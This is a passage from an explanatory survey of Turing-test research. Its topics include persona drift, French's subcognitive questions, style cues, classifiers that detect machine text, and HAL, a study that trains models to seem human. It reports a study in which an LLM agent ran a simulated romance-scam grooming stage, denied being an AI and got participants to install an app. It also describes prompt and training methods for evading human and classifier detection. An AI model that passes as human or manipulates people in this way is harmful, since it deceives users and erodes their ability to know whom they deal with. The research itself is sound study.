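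Segersven and Henttonen print an exchange in which a judge asked a good personal question but ignored the content of the answers. The judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One said not to worry so much about what others think, and to keep doing the things you like even if they are a bit embarrassing. The other said to start exercising earlier and to buy Bitcoin on turning 18. The judge chose the first witness as the human because of a missing comma and a colloquial verb. Segersven and Henttonen use the exchange to illustrate how colloquial language misled judges, so the second witness was presumably the human.

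The judge could also check the Bitcoin answer. Bitcoin has existed only since 2009, so a person who could have bought it at 18 was at most about 35 when the Finnish games took place in 2026. If that witness later mentioned a grown-up daughter, the judge could ask about the contradiction. The advice not to worry about other people's opinions fits almost any life, so it gives a judge nothing to follow up.

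Readers can also trust personal material too much. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman reported that first-person wording and talk about family misled people trying to recognise machine-written text. Readers took these features as signs of a human author, but language models can easily write about "my husband and our two boys". The value of such cues may depend on the kind of text. In *A moral Turing test*, a 2026 study of moral justifications, first-person wording significantly affected how often people detected the machine's text, and the researchers think such cues helped them.

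### Personas in long conversations

A machine witness has to stay in character as well as keep its facts consistent. Researchers call a model's gradual departure from its assigned character "persona drift". According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), a 2024 study by Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model, talked to a copy of itself.

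To measure drift, *SPASM* (2026) asked the model a fixed set of questions about its persona before the conversation started. Before each later turn, it gave a separate copy of the model the conversation so far, asked the same questions, and measured how far the answers had moved in meaning from the original ones. The questions and answers were kept out of the conversation itself so they couldn't reinforce the persona.

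Direct questions may miss the drift. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, cite earlier work in which models still gave answers that fitted their persona when asked about it, but showed less of it unprompted in free conversation. They studied this drift in 1,200 conversations with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with moderate or severe ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, four models that hadn't seen the persona prompt rated the student's symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54.

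| What the student model received along the way | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5 | 7.6 | none |
| A two-sentence reminder of its persona | 26.6–26.9 | 10.6–10.9 | 22–27% |
| The full persona again | 26.2–26.3 | 12.9–13.2 | 35–38% |
| Advice on the particular behaviours that had faded | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

By the end of the conversation, a model without help had lost nearly three quarters of its symptoms. Leins and colleagues discuss two likely causes. The persona prompt becomes a smaller part of the model's input as the conversation grows, and training for agreeableness may pull the model away from socially awkward characters. Advice worked best when a second model compared the student's recent and earlier behaviour and wrote the correction.

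These numbers probably exaggerate the problem for a machine in a Turing test. The researchers chose these personas because they had drifted in earlier work, and left out milder and default ones because those hardly had. They also didn't compare the personas with real people. A real student with ADHD might seem less distracted after ten minutes with a friend, or talk about something that makes the symptoms less likely to show.

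The persona of a casual young person who writes short messages may be easier to maintain, because each short message in the conversation is an example for the next. GPT-5 won more than half of its 15-minute games against real people, in conversations nearly as long as these. Its persona may have drifted without the judges noticing, but any drift did not reliably give it away.

The subject of a conversation also affects how closely a model keeps to its character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tested models in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of several areas. It used the numbers a model computes internally as it writes to estimate how close the model was to its usual assistant character. Models stayed close to that character when they discussed coding or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations about emotional problems and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness.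 Those models started as assistants, so the study doesn't show whether an emotional question would also push a model out of a human role. It does suggest that a judge can't count on pressure to make a model return to its assistant character.

Developers can also train a model to play a part instead of only prompting it. *Point of Order* (2025) tested this in simulated public meetings by measuring how reliably a classifier could match each speech to its speaker. Between the early and late parts of a meeting, this measure shifted by an average of 0.128 for models with only a prompt and 0.080 for models with further training. The trained models often became easier to recognise as the meeting went on.

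This research suggests that asking for the sister's name again is a poor test, because models retain stated facts best. Comparing how a witness behaves at the beginning and end of the conversation might work better. But people also relax, get bored and change their tone as they talk, so a judge would need to know how much people normally change before treating a change as a sign of a machine.

### A week of messages

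Gressel and colleagues studied much longer contact to find out whether a language model could do the trust-building stage of a romance scam, in which workers befriend a victim before anyone mentions money. They told volunteers they would get to know two people over WhatsApp, chatting with each for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days. One partner was in fact an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with an invented life story and daily summaries of earlier chats. The other was a person with six hours of training. Of the 32 volunteers who started, 22 finished.

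On questionnaires at the end, participants trusted the machine more than the person (p = 0.007 for the overall score). They had also sent it 70 to 80% of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten of the 22 participants (46%) did so for the machine and four (18%) for the person. The size of this gap is quite uncertain because the sample was small and the two partners recommended different apps.

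The machine made memory errors, such as forgetting a participant's name and introducing itself again. Participants readily accepted excuses such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today". Some doubted that their partner was human, usually because their partner seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided that it was. One participant asked her partner whether he was using AI to answer her. He said that he was typing between work projects, and she came to believe he was a programmer who worked from home and missed his parents. She could not check any of this, but it explained his behaviour well enough to remove her suspicion.

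When the researchers revealed that one partner was a language model, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, since people who know there was a machine reinterpret oddities they had excused. That may explain why the signs seemed clear afterwards, but it can't explain why the answers were right. People guessing at random would have been right about half the time, and the chance of 20 or more correct guesses out of 22 is less than one in ten thousand.

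Scored as a three-party test, this gives the machine a win rate of 9%, compared with 59% for GPT-5 in the 15-minute games. The comparison is rough, because the models were older and the participants hadn't known they would have to judge. Still, a week of messages evidently contained enough information to identify this machine, though people used it only once they knew there was a machine to find. It is less clear whether that information had anything to do with memory or a consistent self. The human partners were taking part as one of their work duties, while the machine was always attentive, and the participant who had asked about AI said the machine's kindness had first made her suspicious.

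Real romance scams can last for months, giving a machine many more chances to contradict itself. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that their seven-day experiment cannot show whether a model would keep up a persona for that long. The distinction between human and machine partners may also be less clear outside the experiment. All 34 scam insiders they asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT daily, including routinely to draft replies from the chat history. A victim who asks such a worker about his childhood may get a model's wording of a life story that people invented.

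## Knowledge that comes from a body, a place and a community

Many people learn the same things from living, such as how a wet towel smells, what it is like to be frightened on a cliff, or where students on a campus eat lunch. A judge who has had the same experience can tell whether an answer about it sounds right, but can't check a stranger's account of their childhood. If a machine with no body and no address can't learn this shared knowledge, questions about it should expose the machine.

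### French's argument

The fullest version of this argument is in Robert French's *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). French, a cognitive scientist, agrees with Turing that a machine able to pass the test would be intelligent. He denies that a machine could pass without having lived much as people do. His argument has five steps:

1. Over a lifetime, people build up a network of unconscious associations between concepts, which depends on their bodies and their culture.
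2. These associations influence their answers to all sorts of questions, including many that seem to have nothing to do with bodies.
3. People from the same culture have similar enough associations that a judge can find out the typical answers by polling some of them before the test.
4. A machine can acquire the same associations only by experiencing the world as people do.
5. A machine that hasn't done so will give less typical answers than the human witness, and the judge will recognise it.

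French calls questions that reveal these associations "subcognitive". His first example uses reaction times, since people recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread". The judge could time a group of people on a list of such words the day before the test, give both witnesses the same list, and pick as the human the one whose times are closer to the group's average. To match those times, a machine would need the right strength for every link between concepts, including links that reflect the order in which people do things, such as breaking the eggs before putting the cake in the oven.

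French adds ordinary-looking questions because critics might object that reaction times have nothing to do with intelligence and that the judge shouldn't be allowed to use them. In one, the witness rates from 0 to 10 how plausible "Flugly" is as a child's name for a teddy bear, and then as the surname of a glamorous film star. French expects people to rate it highly for the bear, because it reminds them of "snugly" and "cuddly", and because even "ugly" brings the Ugly Duckling to mind. He expects a very low rating for the film star. In another question, the witness rates "dry leaves as hiding places". Dictionary definitions of leaves don't mention hiding, but anyone who has seen children play in an autumn garden will make the connection, and French suggests a score of about 4. The judge asks 50 to 100 questions like these and compares the witness's answers with those of the people polled.

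French thinks such questions reveal even a witness's anatomy. He imagines a being exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees. Its experiences of cycling, long trousers and crowded corridors would be quite different from ours, so its associations would differ too, and a judge could detect this by text alone. *Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000) makes the same claim about physical differences in general. French sees this as a fault in the test, and compares it to a test for flight devised by islanders who know no flying animals except seagulls. They certify that something flies only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen, so helicopters would fail even though they fly.

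### What people's writing already contains

The fourth step has turned out to be the weakest. French considers two ways a machine might manage without having lived a human life. It could look up the associations, but nobody has written a dictionary entry for "Flugly". Programmers could also poll people and enter the associations by hand, but there are practically unlimited made-up words to ask about. He doesn't consider that a program might work out the associations from what people write about other things.

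Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, did this with a search engine. He measured how strongly people associate X with Y by the share of web pages containing Y on which X appears within ten words of it:

$$\frac{\text{hits}(X \text{ near } Y)}{\text{hits}(Y)}$$

For "Flugly", he searched for words beginning with "Flu". They appeared near "bear" on 421 of 508,833 pages about teddy bears, near "accountant" on 4 of 21,682 pages that mentioned movies, and near "actress" on 1 of 12,216 pages that mentioned glamour. He converted these shares to a scale from 1 to 10, which gave the bear 10, the accountant 2 and the actress 1. French had put the three in the same order. When asked to rate things as musical instruments, the program gave coconut shells 10, radios 4 and banana peels 1. Eleven years earlier, French had suggested 3 or 4 for radios.

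This was a fairly weak demonstration. The one page that linked "Flu" with a glamorous actress was about an advertising campaign for milk, and the matching word was "Fluid". Turney's scale always gave the lowest item 1 and the highest 10, so with three items only their order and the middle score could be wrong. When he had the program rate smells, a wet bath towel and a hospital corridor both got 5, because the search found nothing and 5 was the default. His evidence that the answers seemed human was an informal survey of colleagues and others. However, he fixed each formula before running the search and made only one attempt per question, which limits how much he could have steered the results.

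Turney was arguing only that a program without a body can answer such questions, and the crudeness of his method helps his case. If counting words on web pages even partly succeeds, much of what French thought people could learn only by living must also be present in their writing. Language models learn from far more text than AltaVista indexed in 2001, and they learn much more from it than which words appear close together.

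French's scoring rule also has a flaw that doesn't depend on how machines learn. His judge picks the witness whose answers are closest to the average, but individual people aren't average. Suppose a typical person's rating differs from the average by σ points and the machine's differs by ε points. Over n questions, their total squared distances from the average are about

$$n\sigma^2 \text{ for the person and } n\varepsilon^2 \text{ for the machine}$$

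The judge will tend to choose the machine whenever its typical difference from the average (ε) is smaller than a person's (σ). If people typically differ from the average by 2 points and the machine by 1, then after 50 questions the person's squared differences add up to about 200 and the machine's to about 50. The machine can win without sharing anyone's associations, as long as it predicts the average better than one person happens to match it. A program trained on the writing of millions of people might do that well. A cleverer judge would also be suspicious of a witness whose answers were too typical.

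### Questions for a witness with hands

In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, French (2012) softened his position somewhat. He thought a computer with enough recordings of people's lives and enough of their online writing could answer questions about emotions and reactions that it could not have answered ten years earlier. But he still expected no machine to pass the test in the foreseeable future, because answering some questions would always require a body.

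In his example, a person puts their palms together with the fingers spread, then folds both middle fingers down until their knuckles touch. The person can still easily separate the tips of the thumbs, index fingers or little fingers, but not those of the ring fingers. Few people know this before they try it.

This question is much better than asking what warmth feels like, because the judge can check the answer with their own hands. Its weakness is that French published it, so a model may have learned the answer from text. French anticipated this objection and replied that there are thousands of other odd facts like it. But a judge would have to discover a new one and then find a witness willing to put down their phone and try it. A refusal such as "nah im good" doesn't help the judge, because either a bored 19-year-old or a machine could write it.

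French's forecast has not held up for the standard test, since GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 both beat real people in more than half their games. His claim about a rigorous questioner is harder to assess, because Jones and Bergen's judges didn't poll anyone beforehand or work through 50 ratings, and a five-minute game is too short for that kind of questioning.

### One word at a time

French's first two steps imply that people and machines form different associations. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, come closer to testing this than the conversational studies do. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks. In 72,191 tests, 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges then decided whether an answer came from a person or a machine. In the word association task, a person or program saw a cue word and replied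 with one word, and the judge had to decide from that alone.

*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, the open preprint of the study by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, reports how the human judges did. The last column is the average of the two before it, so guessing would give 50%.

| Task | Human answers judged human | Machine answers judged machine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word association | 58% | 47% | 53% |
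| Describing a picture | 67% | 46% | 57% |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% |
| Naming a picture's main colour | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Listing three things in a picture | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| Eye movements over a picture | 63% | 50% | 57% |

Word associations helped judges the least. Judges took associations from GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, for human 59% of the time, about as often as they did those from real people. Even Word2Vec, a much simpler program that represents each word by the words that appear near it, fooled them 42% of the time.

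Simple AI judges did much better on the same words. The researchers trained a classifier on embeddings of answers labelled as human or machine. On the picture descriptions, a similar classifier recognised 72% of the human ones and 83% of the machine ones without access to the pictures. These programs are a fair stand-in for French's judge, who also studies many people's answers before the test. The machines' associations therefore differed from people's, as French predicted, but a person who saw one word and hadn't polled anyone could hardly tell.

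The comparison somewhat favors the classifiers, because they were trained and most of the human judges were not. When Zhang and colleagues retrained the classifiers on only as many examples as people saw in a separate experiment with feedback, the classifiers still did better than people on word association, about as well on conversation, and worse on picture descriptions. The classifiers also did worse on answers from AI systems that weren't in their training data, though they still beat people on word association and picture descriptions. In conversation, they did slightly worse than people on unfamiliar systems, but they saw only single sentences, while the human judges read whole conversations.

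Eye movements are the most bodily evidence in the study, since they record where a person looked. Judges were poor at reading them. When the researchers laid the same eye movements over a different picture, where they no longer made sense, judges got only 50% right. Judges did notice cruder fakes, such as a gaze fixed on one random spot, in 82% of cases. A judge may therefore see evidence from a living body without knowing what it should look like.

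The headline figures mostly describe older systems, such as GPT-3 and the chatbot BlenderBot, since Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022) reported exactly the same percentages for all three language tasks in an earlier version with 25,650 tests and 26 AI systems. The final study also tested newer systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, in longer conversations. A current model's associations could be closer to people's than GPT-3's were, or further away if training a model to be an assistant narrows them as it narrows its metaphors.

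In most of these tests, judges only read what others had written. The team also ran a live version on a phone app, in which the judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Judges told them apart every time, even when the human witness was trying to sound like a machine. They asked about age and family, and they noticed that the model discussed technical chemistry with suspicious ease. The model sometimes said it was an AI, for instance when a question was unsafe. The team then ran 188 more games using LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards switched off, and judges made some mistakes. Some of the original success probably came from the model's safety training rather than its lack of a body.

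### Fluent without practising

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, came to the same problem by studying people who talk well about things they have never done. He had spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, and according to Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, he realised he was so immersed in their language that he could essentially pass as one of them. Collins calls this interactional expertise, which means being fluent in a group's language without being able to do what its members do.

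He and his colleagues test for it with an imitation game between people. The judge belongs to a group and questions two hidden witnesses, one a real member and the other pretending to be one. In *The imitation game*, Reisz (2017) describes a day in Cardiff as a judge, typing questions to a man and to a woman pretending to be a man. Turing started from nearly the same game, but with a man pretending to be a woman.

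In another version, colour-blind people talked about colour. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) reports that judges couldn't tell them from people with normal colour vision. This is understandable because someone who can't distinguish red from green has still spent a lifetime hearing about ripe tomatoes, traffic lights and clashing clothes.

Collins (2004) argues in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* that a community's language depends on the bodies of its members, so a species without colour vision would presumably never have developed our talk about colour. But an individual who lives in the community can learn its language without having that kind of body.

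If Collins is right, French's being with eyes on its knees might pass as human, provided it had grown up among us and listened. A colour-blind witness is about the closest real case, since the sense organs differ and the judges failed to notice. French could answer that the judges asked ordinary questions instead of asking for a hundred ratings tested in advance, and that a colour-blind person shares nearly everything else about human life, including feeling hunger, climbing stairs and living with other people. A language model has none of these experiences. It has been exposed to more human talk than any person, but for most of its training it read conversations without taking part in them.

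Human pretenders and language models also tend to make different mistakes. Segersven and Henttonen report that in games between people, judging by language has consistently been the most accurate strategy, because outsiders don't quite talk like locals, but it was the worst strategy when the pretender was ChatGPT. People who are used to spotting human imposters may therefore be looking for the mistake that a model is least likely to make.

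### Rock climbers

*Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (Segersven and Arminen, 2025) reports a pilot study that tried Collins's kind of game on a language model. Rock climbers asked questions they thought would distinguish a fellow climber from ChatGPT-4. The model passed as a climber in several areas of talk but fell short on the bodily experience of climbing. According to Segersven and Henttonen's summary, its answers had the slang and the facts but were unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training.

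This is the best evidence so far that a language model's lack of a body can show in its conversation. However, it comes from a pilot with one model, now several generations old, and does not establish the cause. A climber acting as judge might ask, "When did you last back off a route?" A real climber might say that her forearms gave out near the top and that she blamed the rain. A chatbot without special instructions would be more likely to explain that fear is natural and that steady breathing helps. The judge would be right to reject that answer, but the advice would give the chatbot away, and a prompt could tell it to stop advising people and admit to something embarrassing. If climbers could still identify a current model after such a prompt, the missing body would be a much better explanation.

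Questions about human experience were of little help to Jones and Bergen's judges, who were in a different position from the climbers. A student who asks a stranger about being in love has no particular answer in mind. The climbers had been frightened in the same way, on the same sort of rock, and presumably talk about it with other climbers all the time. Segersven and Henttonen argue that judges need shared criteria for who belongs, and that these exist only where a group is active and has a common language. On that view, a question about fear may work well for a climber and badly for everyone else. Other groups could try this fairly easily with the browser-based Competence Imitation Game, which Segersven and Mannila (2025) designed to help colleagues discover what knowledge and experience remain uniquely human.

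### Where the witness is

A machine pretending to be a person in a Turing test has to pretend to be in a physical place. Finnish judges who relied on signs of a body or physical surroundings were right as often as they were wrong. But there were only 14 such exchanges, so the true identification ratio could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the result is very weak evidence of whether such signs help. Judges who relied on these signs were less confident in their final verdicts (a standardised coefficient of −0.40, p = .012).

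Weather questions did badly in Jones and Bergen's American games. When the players are strangers recruited online, the judge doesn't know where the witness is, so can't check a claim that it is raining. The question should be more useful between two students on the same campus, who can both look out of the window. But a model can still guess, and in San Diego a sensible guess will usually be right.

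Jones and Bergen suggest that common ground explains why students did better than online participants. Whatever the students' advantage was, it clearly helped against LLaMA, the weaker imitator, but may not have helped at all against GPT-4.5. With the persona, LLaMA's win rate was about 20 points lower among students, too large a gap to attribute to chance. GPT-4.5's was only a few points lower, which could easily be chance.

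Shared knowledge of the campus may also explain little of the students' lead over the online participants. That lead was largest in games with questions about logic and mathematics or about current events, which have little to do with knowing the campus. Students were also more likely to ask about logic and mathematics, while online participants more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo. Knowing the same news and slang is a kind of common ground too, but people all over the country have it, as does software trained on the internet.

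### How far common ground protects anyone

A local question can expose a machine only if the judge knows the answer, a real member of the group knows it, and the machine can't find it out. Meeting all three conditions is hard. Everyone on a course knows who teaches it, but so does anyone who reads the department's website. What the lecturer knocked over this morning isn't on any website, but real students who missed the lecture don't know about it either.

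Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of students were in that lecture and that a machine never guesses the answer correctly. A witness who answers correctly is then certainly human. But 80% of the real students can't answer either, so a judge who relies on this question alone will be right only 60% of the time. A few such questions about different events would work much better, unless the same students knew all the answers. The wording also matters, because a question like "Did you see him knock over the projector?" reveals what happened, and a machine only has to say yes.

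Like shared memories, local questions mainly help when someone claims a particular identity, such as an unfamiliar member of a class chat or a supposed colleague who asks for a password. A real person may never have been to San Diego. A judge who relies on shared background to identify humans will reject people like the Finnish Somalis who had trouble passing as majority Finns, and may accept a model with information from the course list.

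## Informal style, mistakes and ignorance

People usually write casually when they chat with a stranger. They skip capitals and commas, use slang, mistype words and admit that they don't know things. Programs can easily imitate these habits, but judges came to treat them as signs of a human because machine writing tends to be more polished and show more knowledge than people's.

### Mistakes on purpose

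Turing had his imagined machine answer a sum slowly and get it wrong, and contest programmers later used the same idea. PC Therapist, which won the first Loebner contest in 1991, made deliberate typing errors. The Economist called this "artificial stupidity" and questioned the use of a computer that can't type.

The chatbot Eugene Goostman supposedly passed the Turing test in 2014, when a third of the 30 judges took it for a human. It posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa who spoke English as a second language, so a judge could blame the boy's age or his English for clumsy grammar or a misunderstood question. Vladimir Veselov, one of its three developers, explained that a boy of that age is "not too old to know everything and not too young to know nothing".

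A program that claims to be a Ukrainian schoolboy changes whom the judge compares it with. Suppose 5% of adult native speakers would give a garbled answer to some question, against 50% of young learners of English and 50% of programs (all invented figures). The garbled answer has a likelihood ratio (human to program) of 0.1 if the judge expects an adult native speaker, but 1 if the judge believes the claim. However, the judge should also consider whom the organisers recruited, and so how likely a hidden human is to be a Ukrainian schoolboy. One of the five chatbots in the 2014 contest claimed to be one. If only one human witness in 50 was, the claim itself has a ratio of 0.1, which leaves the program no better off than if the judge had expected an adult native speaker.

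Eugene also made mistakes that a real 13-year-old would not make, even one who knew little about the world. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has, Eugene answered, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" It gave almost exactly the same answer about an ant.

Turing expected a faulty machine to give itself away by making the wrong kind of mistake, and a simple calculation supports him. Suppose a judge asks five easy questions that 90% of people can answer and five hard ones that 10% can answer. People will get five right on average, and so will a machine that knows every answer but gives a wrong one half the time, at random. But the machine will miss at least two of the easy questions in 81% of games, while a person will do so in only 8%. To avoid this, the machine has to estimate how many people know each answer. Language models may be good at that,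 since they are trained on so much human writing, but they also have to use those estimates when choosing which questions to get wrong.

### What persona prompts ask for

Eugene's designers had to excuse their program's ignorance, whereas a persona prompt has to make a language model show less knowledge and write less well than it can. Jones and Bergen told the model to play an introverted 19-year-old with little knowledge of the world. They suggested slang such as "fr" (for real) and "ngl" (not gonna lie), and asked it to keep most messages under 30 characters. They also advised it to avoid symbols that are awkward to type, and mentioned that the rules allowed swearing if it wasn't abusive.

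Several of the instructions call for moderation, such as using slang but not "every other word" and asking questions back but not in every reply. But the instructions ban apostrophes and final full stops entirely. People are rarely so consistent, partly because their phones insert some apostrophes for them. A judge could in principle notice that a witness always left out the same punctuation, but a handful of very short messages gives little chance to.

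The prompt described a character who knows little, but it also included a news summary with the German election result and Canada's new prime minister. The model had to infer which of these a 19-year-old gamer would have noticed.

Assistants don't write like this by default because their developers train them to give complete, polite and correct answers, which users want and human raters reward during training. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the result in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people and 31 models play customers with the same 165 airline and shopping problems, all talking to the same customer-service program. The table compares the people with GPT-4o.

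| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Trying a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

People may be curter with a customer-service program than with a stranger in a chat, so the exact rates may not carry over to a Turing test, but the direction of the difference is clear enough. Newer models have similar habits. In *TRACER* (2026), which also tested models as customers, they were criticized as "too clean". A lack of human imperfection counted against Google's Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao models in 94% to 99% of cases.

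Telling a model about these differences doesn't necessarily remove them. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona for GPT-5-mini based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to the human rates, but the model's overall score for resembling people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The experiment was small, and the score covers many things besides style, such as how the model rated the service afterwards. A persona that only has to fool a judge for five minutes can be much cruder than one that has to behave like a real customer throughout.

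### When colloquial language backfired

The Finnish test has the clearest case of a style cue that misled judges. Sixteen of Segersven and Henttonen's 36 judges cited colloquial language as a reason, in 23 exchanges altogether, and always took it as a sign of a human. They were right in 2 exchanges, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6, which gives an identification ratio of −0.57. If they had been guessing, a result this bad among the 17 decided verdicts would come up about once in 850 tries. (Some judges contributed more than one verdict, so the true odds are somewhat less extreme.)

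The colloquial Finnish that judges used as a cue was therefore quite informative, but it indicated that the writer was probably the machine.

In the exchange about advice to one's ten-year-old self, colloquial Finnish seems to have misled the judge. The answer that the judge took for human, presumably the machine's, has "et" for "että" (that), "mee" for "mene" (go) and "olis" for "olisi" (would be). It uses a singular verb after "others", as Finns do in speech, and omits most of the commas that written Finnish requires. The other answer, about exercise and Bitcoin, is in nearly standard Finnish with all its commas.

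The model's prompt had told it to use everyday expressions and not to write "too formally or too perfectly", so a judge who took the comma and the verb as signs of a human was relying on a style the prompt had asked for. The content of the answer is still typical of an assistant, gently reassuring the reader that things won't always work out and that this is fine.

The human witnesses had no such instructions. Participants were 37 years old on average, and some of them evidently wrote to a stranger in a university experiment much as they would write an email, while the model was playing a younger person typing on a phone. With a different prompt or younger witnesses, colloquial language might have been a sign of a human instead of the model.

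### Ignorance and rudeness

Judges in Jones and Bergen's games were much more accurate when they relied on ignorance than the Finnish judges were when they relied on slang, even though the persona prompt asked for both modest knowledge and slang. The difference probably isn't due to the accuracy figures combining games against every machine, including models without a persona. Those models had no persona that called for limited knowledge, but they also wrote formally, so including them should have helped judges who relied on style just as much. More likely, slang is easier to fake, because a model can use it in any message, whatever the judge says. Ignorance only comes up when a judge asks about something the witness might not know, and the model's answer then has to fit what its character would know. Few judges asked such questions, though, so the accuracy figure for ignorance is less certain.

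Ignorance helps judges tell humans from machines only when the machines have extensive knowledge. ELIZA has none, and some judges mistook its ignorance for a sign that it was human. One chose it with 100% confidence, calling it a "typical confused person". Another noticed that it was being unhelpful, "which AI doesn't know how to do". These judges were expecting a modern assistant, as were those who thought an AI wouldn't be rude.

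Another reason rudeness is a poor cue is that judges disagree about what it means. In one game, a judge picked ELIZA over a real person, explaining, "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile". The person was presumably trying to be judged human.

### What a classifier still finds

A program trained on thousands of labelled examples does better than judges who rely on such hunches. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine freely downloadable models reply to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. They trained a classifier to tell the models' replies from people's. When the models were given only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time.

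The researchers then tried to make the replies harder to detect:

- Adding the description of the user in the first place had made almost no difference.
- Ten examples of the user's real replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 points.
- Relevant earlier posts by the same user lowered it by another 2 to 10 points.
- Further training on people's replies helped some models and made others easier to detect.
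- Writing 20 replies and keeping the one that looked most human typically took off another 5 to 10 points.

After all this, the classifier was still right 70 to 80% of the time. The most persistent difference between human and model replies was emotional tone, meaning how positive or negative they were and how they scored on "toxicity", a measure of insulting or aggressive language. Models trained as assistants were generally easier to detect than versions without that training, which fits the toxicity difference, since assistant training discourages insults.

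Two differences may explain why describing the user helped so little here, although a persona prompt helped GPT-4.5 so much. First, Jones and Bergen's persona gave exact instructions about punctuation and length, while these descriptions summarised a user's interests and manner. Examples of the user's writing, which are also concrete, did help. Second, a persona only has to match what a human judge expects, whereas a classifier relies on patterns learned from its training examples.

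The models' replies were probably easier for the classifier to detect because eight of the nine models were small and the researchers asked for one-sentence replies, a limit that people on Reddit don't follow. The one large model, with 70 billion parameters, was no harder to detect than the small ones, but it dates from 2024.

*Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) found that models further trained on real posts wrote replies much closer to human ones than models given only a prompt did, but a classifier could still tell their replies from human ones. The models given only a prompt wrote needlessly complicated sentences, as their use of conjunctions showed. *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026) also reliably distinguished human from machine text in tests with six models, and found that programs trained on machine-written text to recognise emotion did badly on text by people.

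The newest comparison, *MIMESIS* (2026), had much stronger models play the human side of conversations with an assistant. A judge could tell Claude Opus 5's conversations from real ones about 92% of the time. For a far smaller model trained to imitate users, the figure was about 89%. The leading general models still scored higher on similarity of writing style, so a closer match in style evidently does not always make a model harder to tell from a person.

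### HAL: training a model on the cues

Researchers who can list what gives machines away can also train a machine to stop doing it. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) did this in *HAL*, short for Human Aligning LLMs, starting from the transcripts of Jones and Bergen's games. They excluded games in which either conversation had fewer than 50 words, which left 557. The original judges had been right in 55% of these.

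To find the cues, Hasan and colleagues used explanations from GPT-5, because the judges' own reasons were often wrong. They showed GPT-5 both conversations from each game and asked it to pick the human and explain its choice in three to five statements. It picked correctly 65% of the time. A program grouped the 2,735 statements by meaning, and a language model condensed the groups into 32 traits, such as "Uses lowercase texting style".

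**Weighing them.** GPT-5 then rated every conversation from 1 to 5 on each trait, without seeing the other conversation from the same game. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, found the weights that best separated people from machines. The score is

$$w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_na_n + b$$

where each a is a rating, each w is that trait's weight and b is a constant. The higher the score, the more human the conversation looks. With all 32 traits the score identified the source of 77.5% of conversations, and with the 16 most heavily weighted it still managed 77.1%. Here are some of those 16. The last column gives the factor by which one extra point on the rating scale multiplies the odds that the witness is human, if the other ratings stay the same.

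| Trait | Weight | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Brief, casual replies | 1.37 | × 3.9 |
| Small typos, uneven punctuation | 0.71 | × 2.0 |
| Lower-case texting style | 0.47 | × 1.6 |
| Admits not knowing | 0.12 | × 1.1 |
| Slang and abbreviations | −0.22 | × 0.8 |
| Playful humour | −0.31 | × 0.7 |
| Niche cultural references | −0.50 | × 0.6 |
| Natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 | × 0.5 |

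Nine of the 16 traits have negative weights, even though GPT-5 had proposed them as signs of a human. This is partly a statistical effect. Slang and brevity tend to occur together, so the method may give brevity too much weight and compensate with a negative weight for slang. But many of the machines in these games were prompted to use slang and dry humour, so a witness who used a lot of slang in those transcripts may really have been more likely to be a machine, as with colloquial Finnish.

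The 77% is probably a little too high, because the researchers tested the traits on the same games they drew them from. A separate test is more convincing. It used 146 conversations between doctors and patients, with people playing the patient in half of them and a machine in the other half. When one human and one machine conversation are picked at random, the human one has the higher score 91% of the time. However, the machine was GPT-3.5, a much older model that wrote longer messages than the people did.

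Eight models wrote 12,600 conversations between an invented patient and a doctor, seven for each of 1,800 patients. GPT-5 scored each conversation on how human it looked. When two conversations about the same patient had clearly different scores, the researchers kept them as a pair, which gave 7,175 pairs. They then trained the models on these pairs using direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce the better example in each pair and less likely to produce the worse one. This step used no conversations by real people.

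Scores rose in all seven models the researchers trained, which ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, with no clear link to model size. In the model they examined closely, Qwen2.5-14B, brevity, the trait with the largest weight, changed the most. Its conversations also became more alike on several traits.

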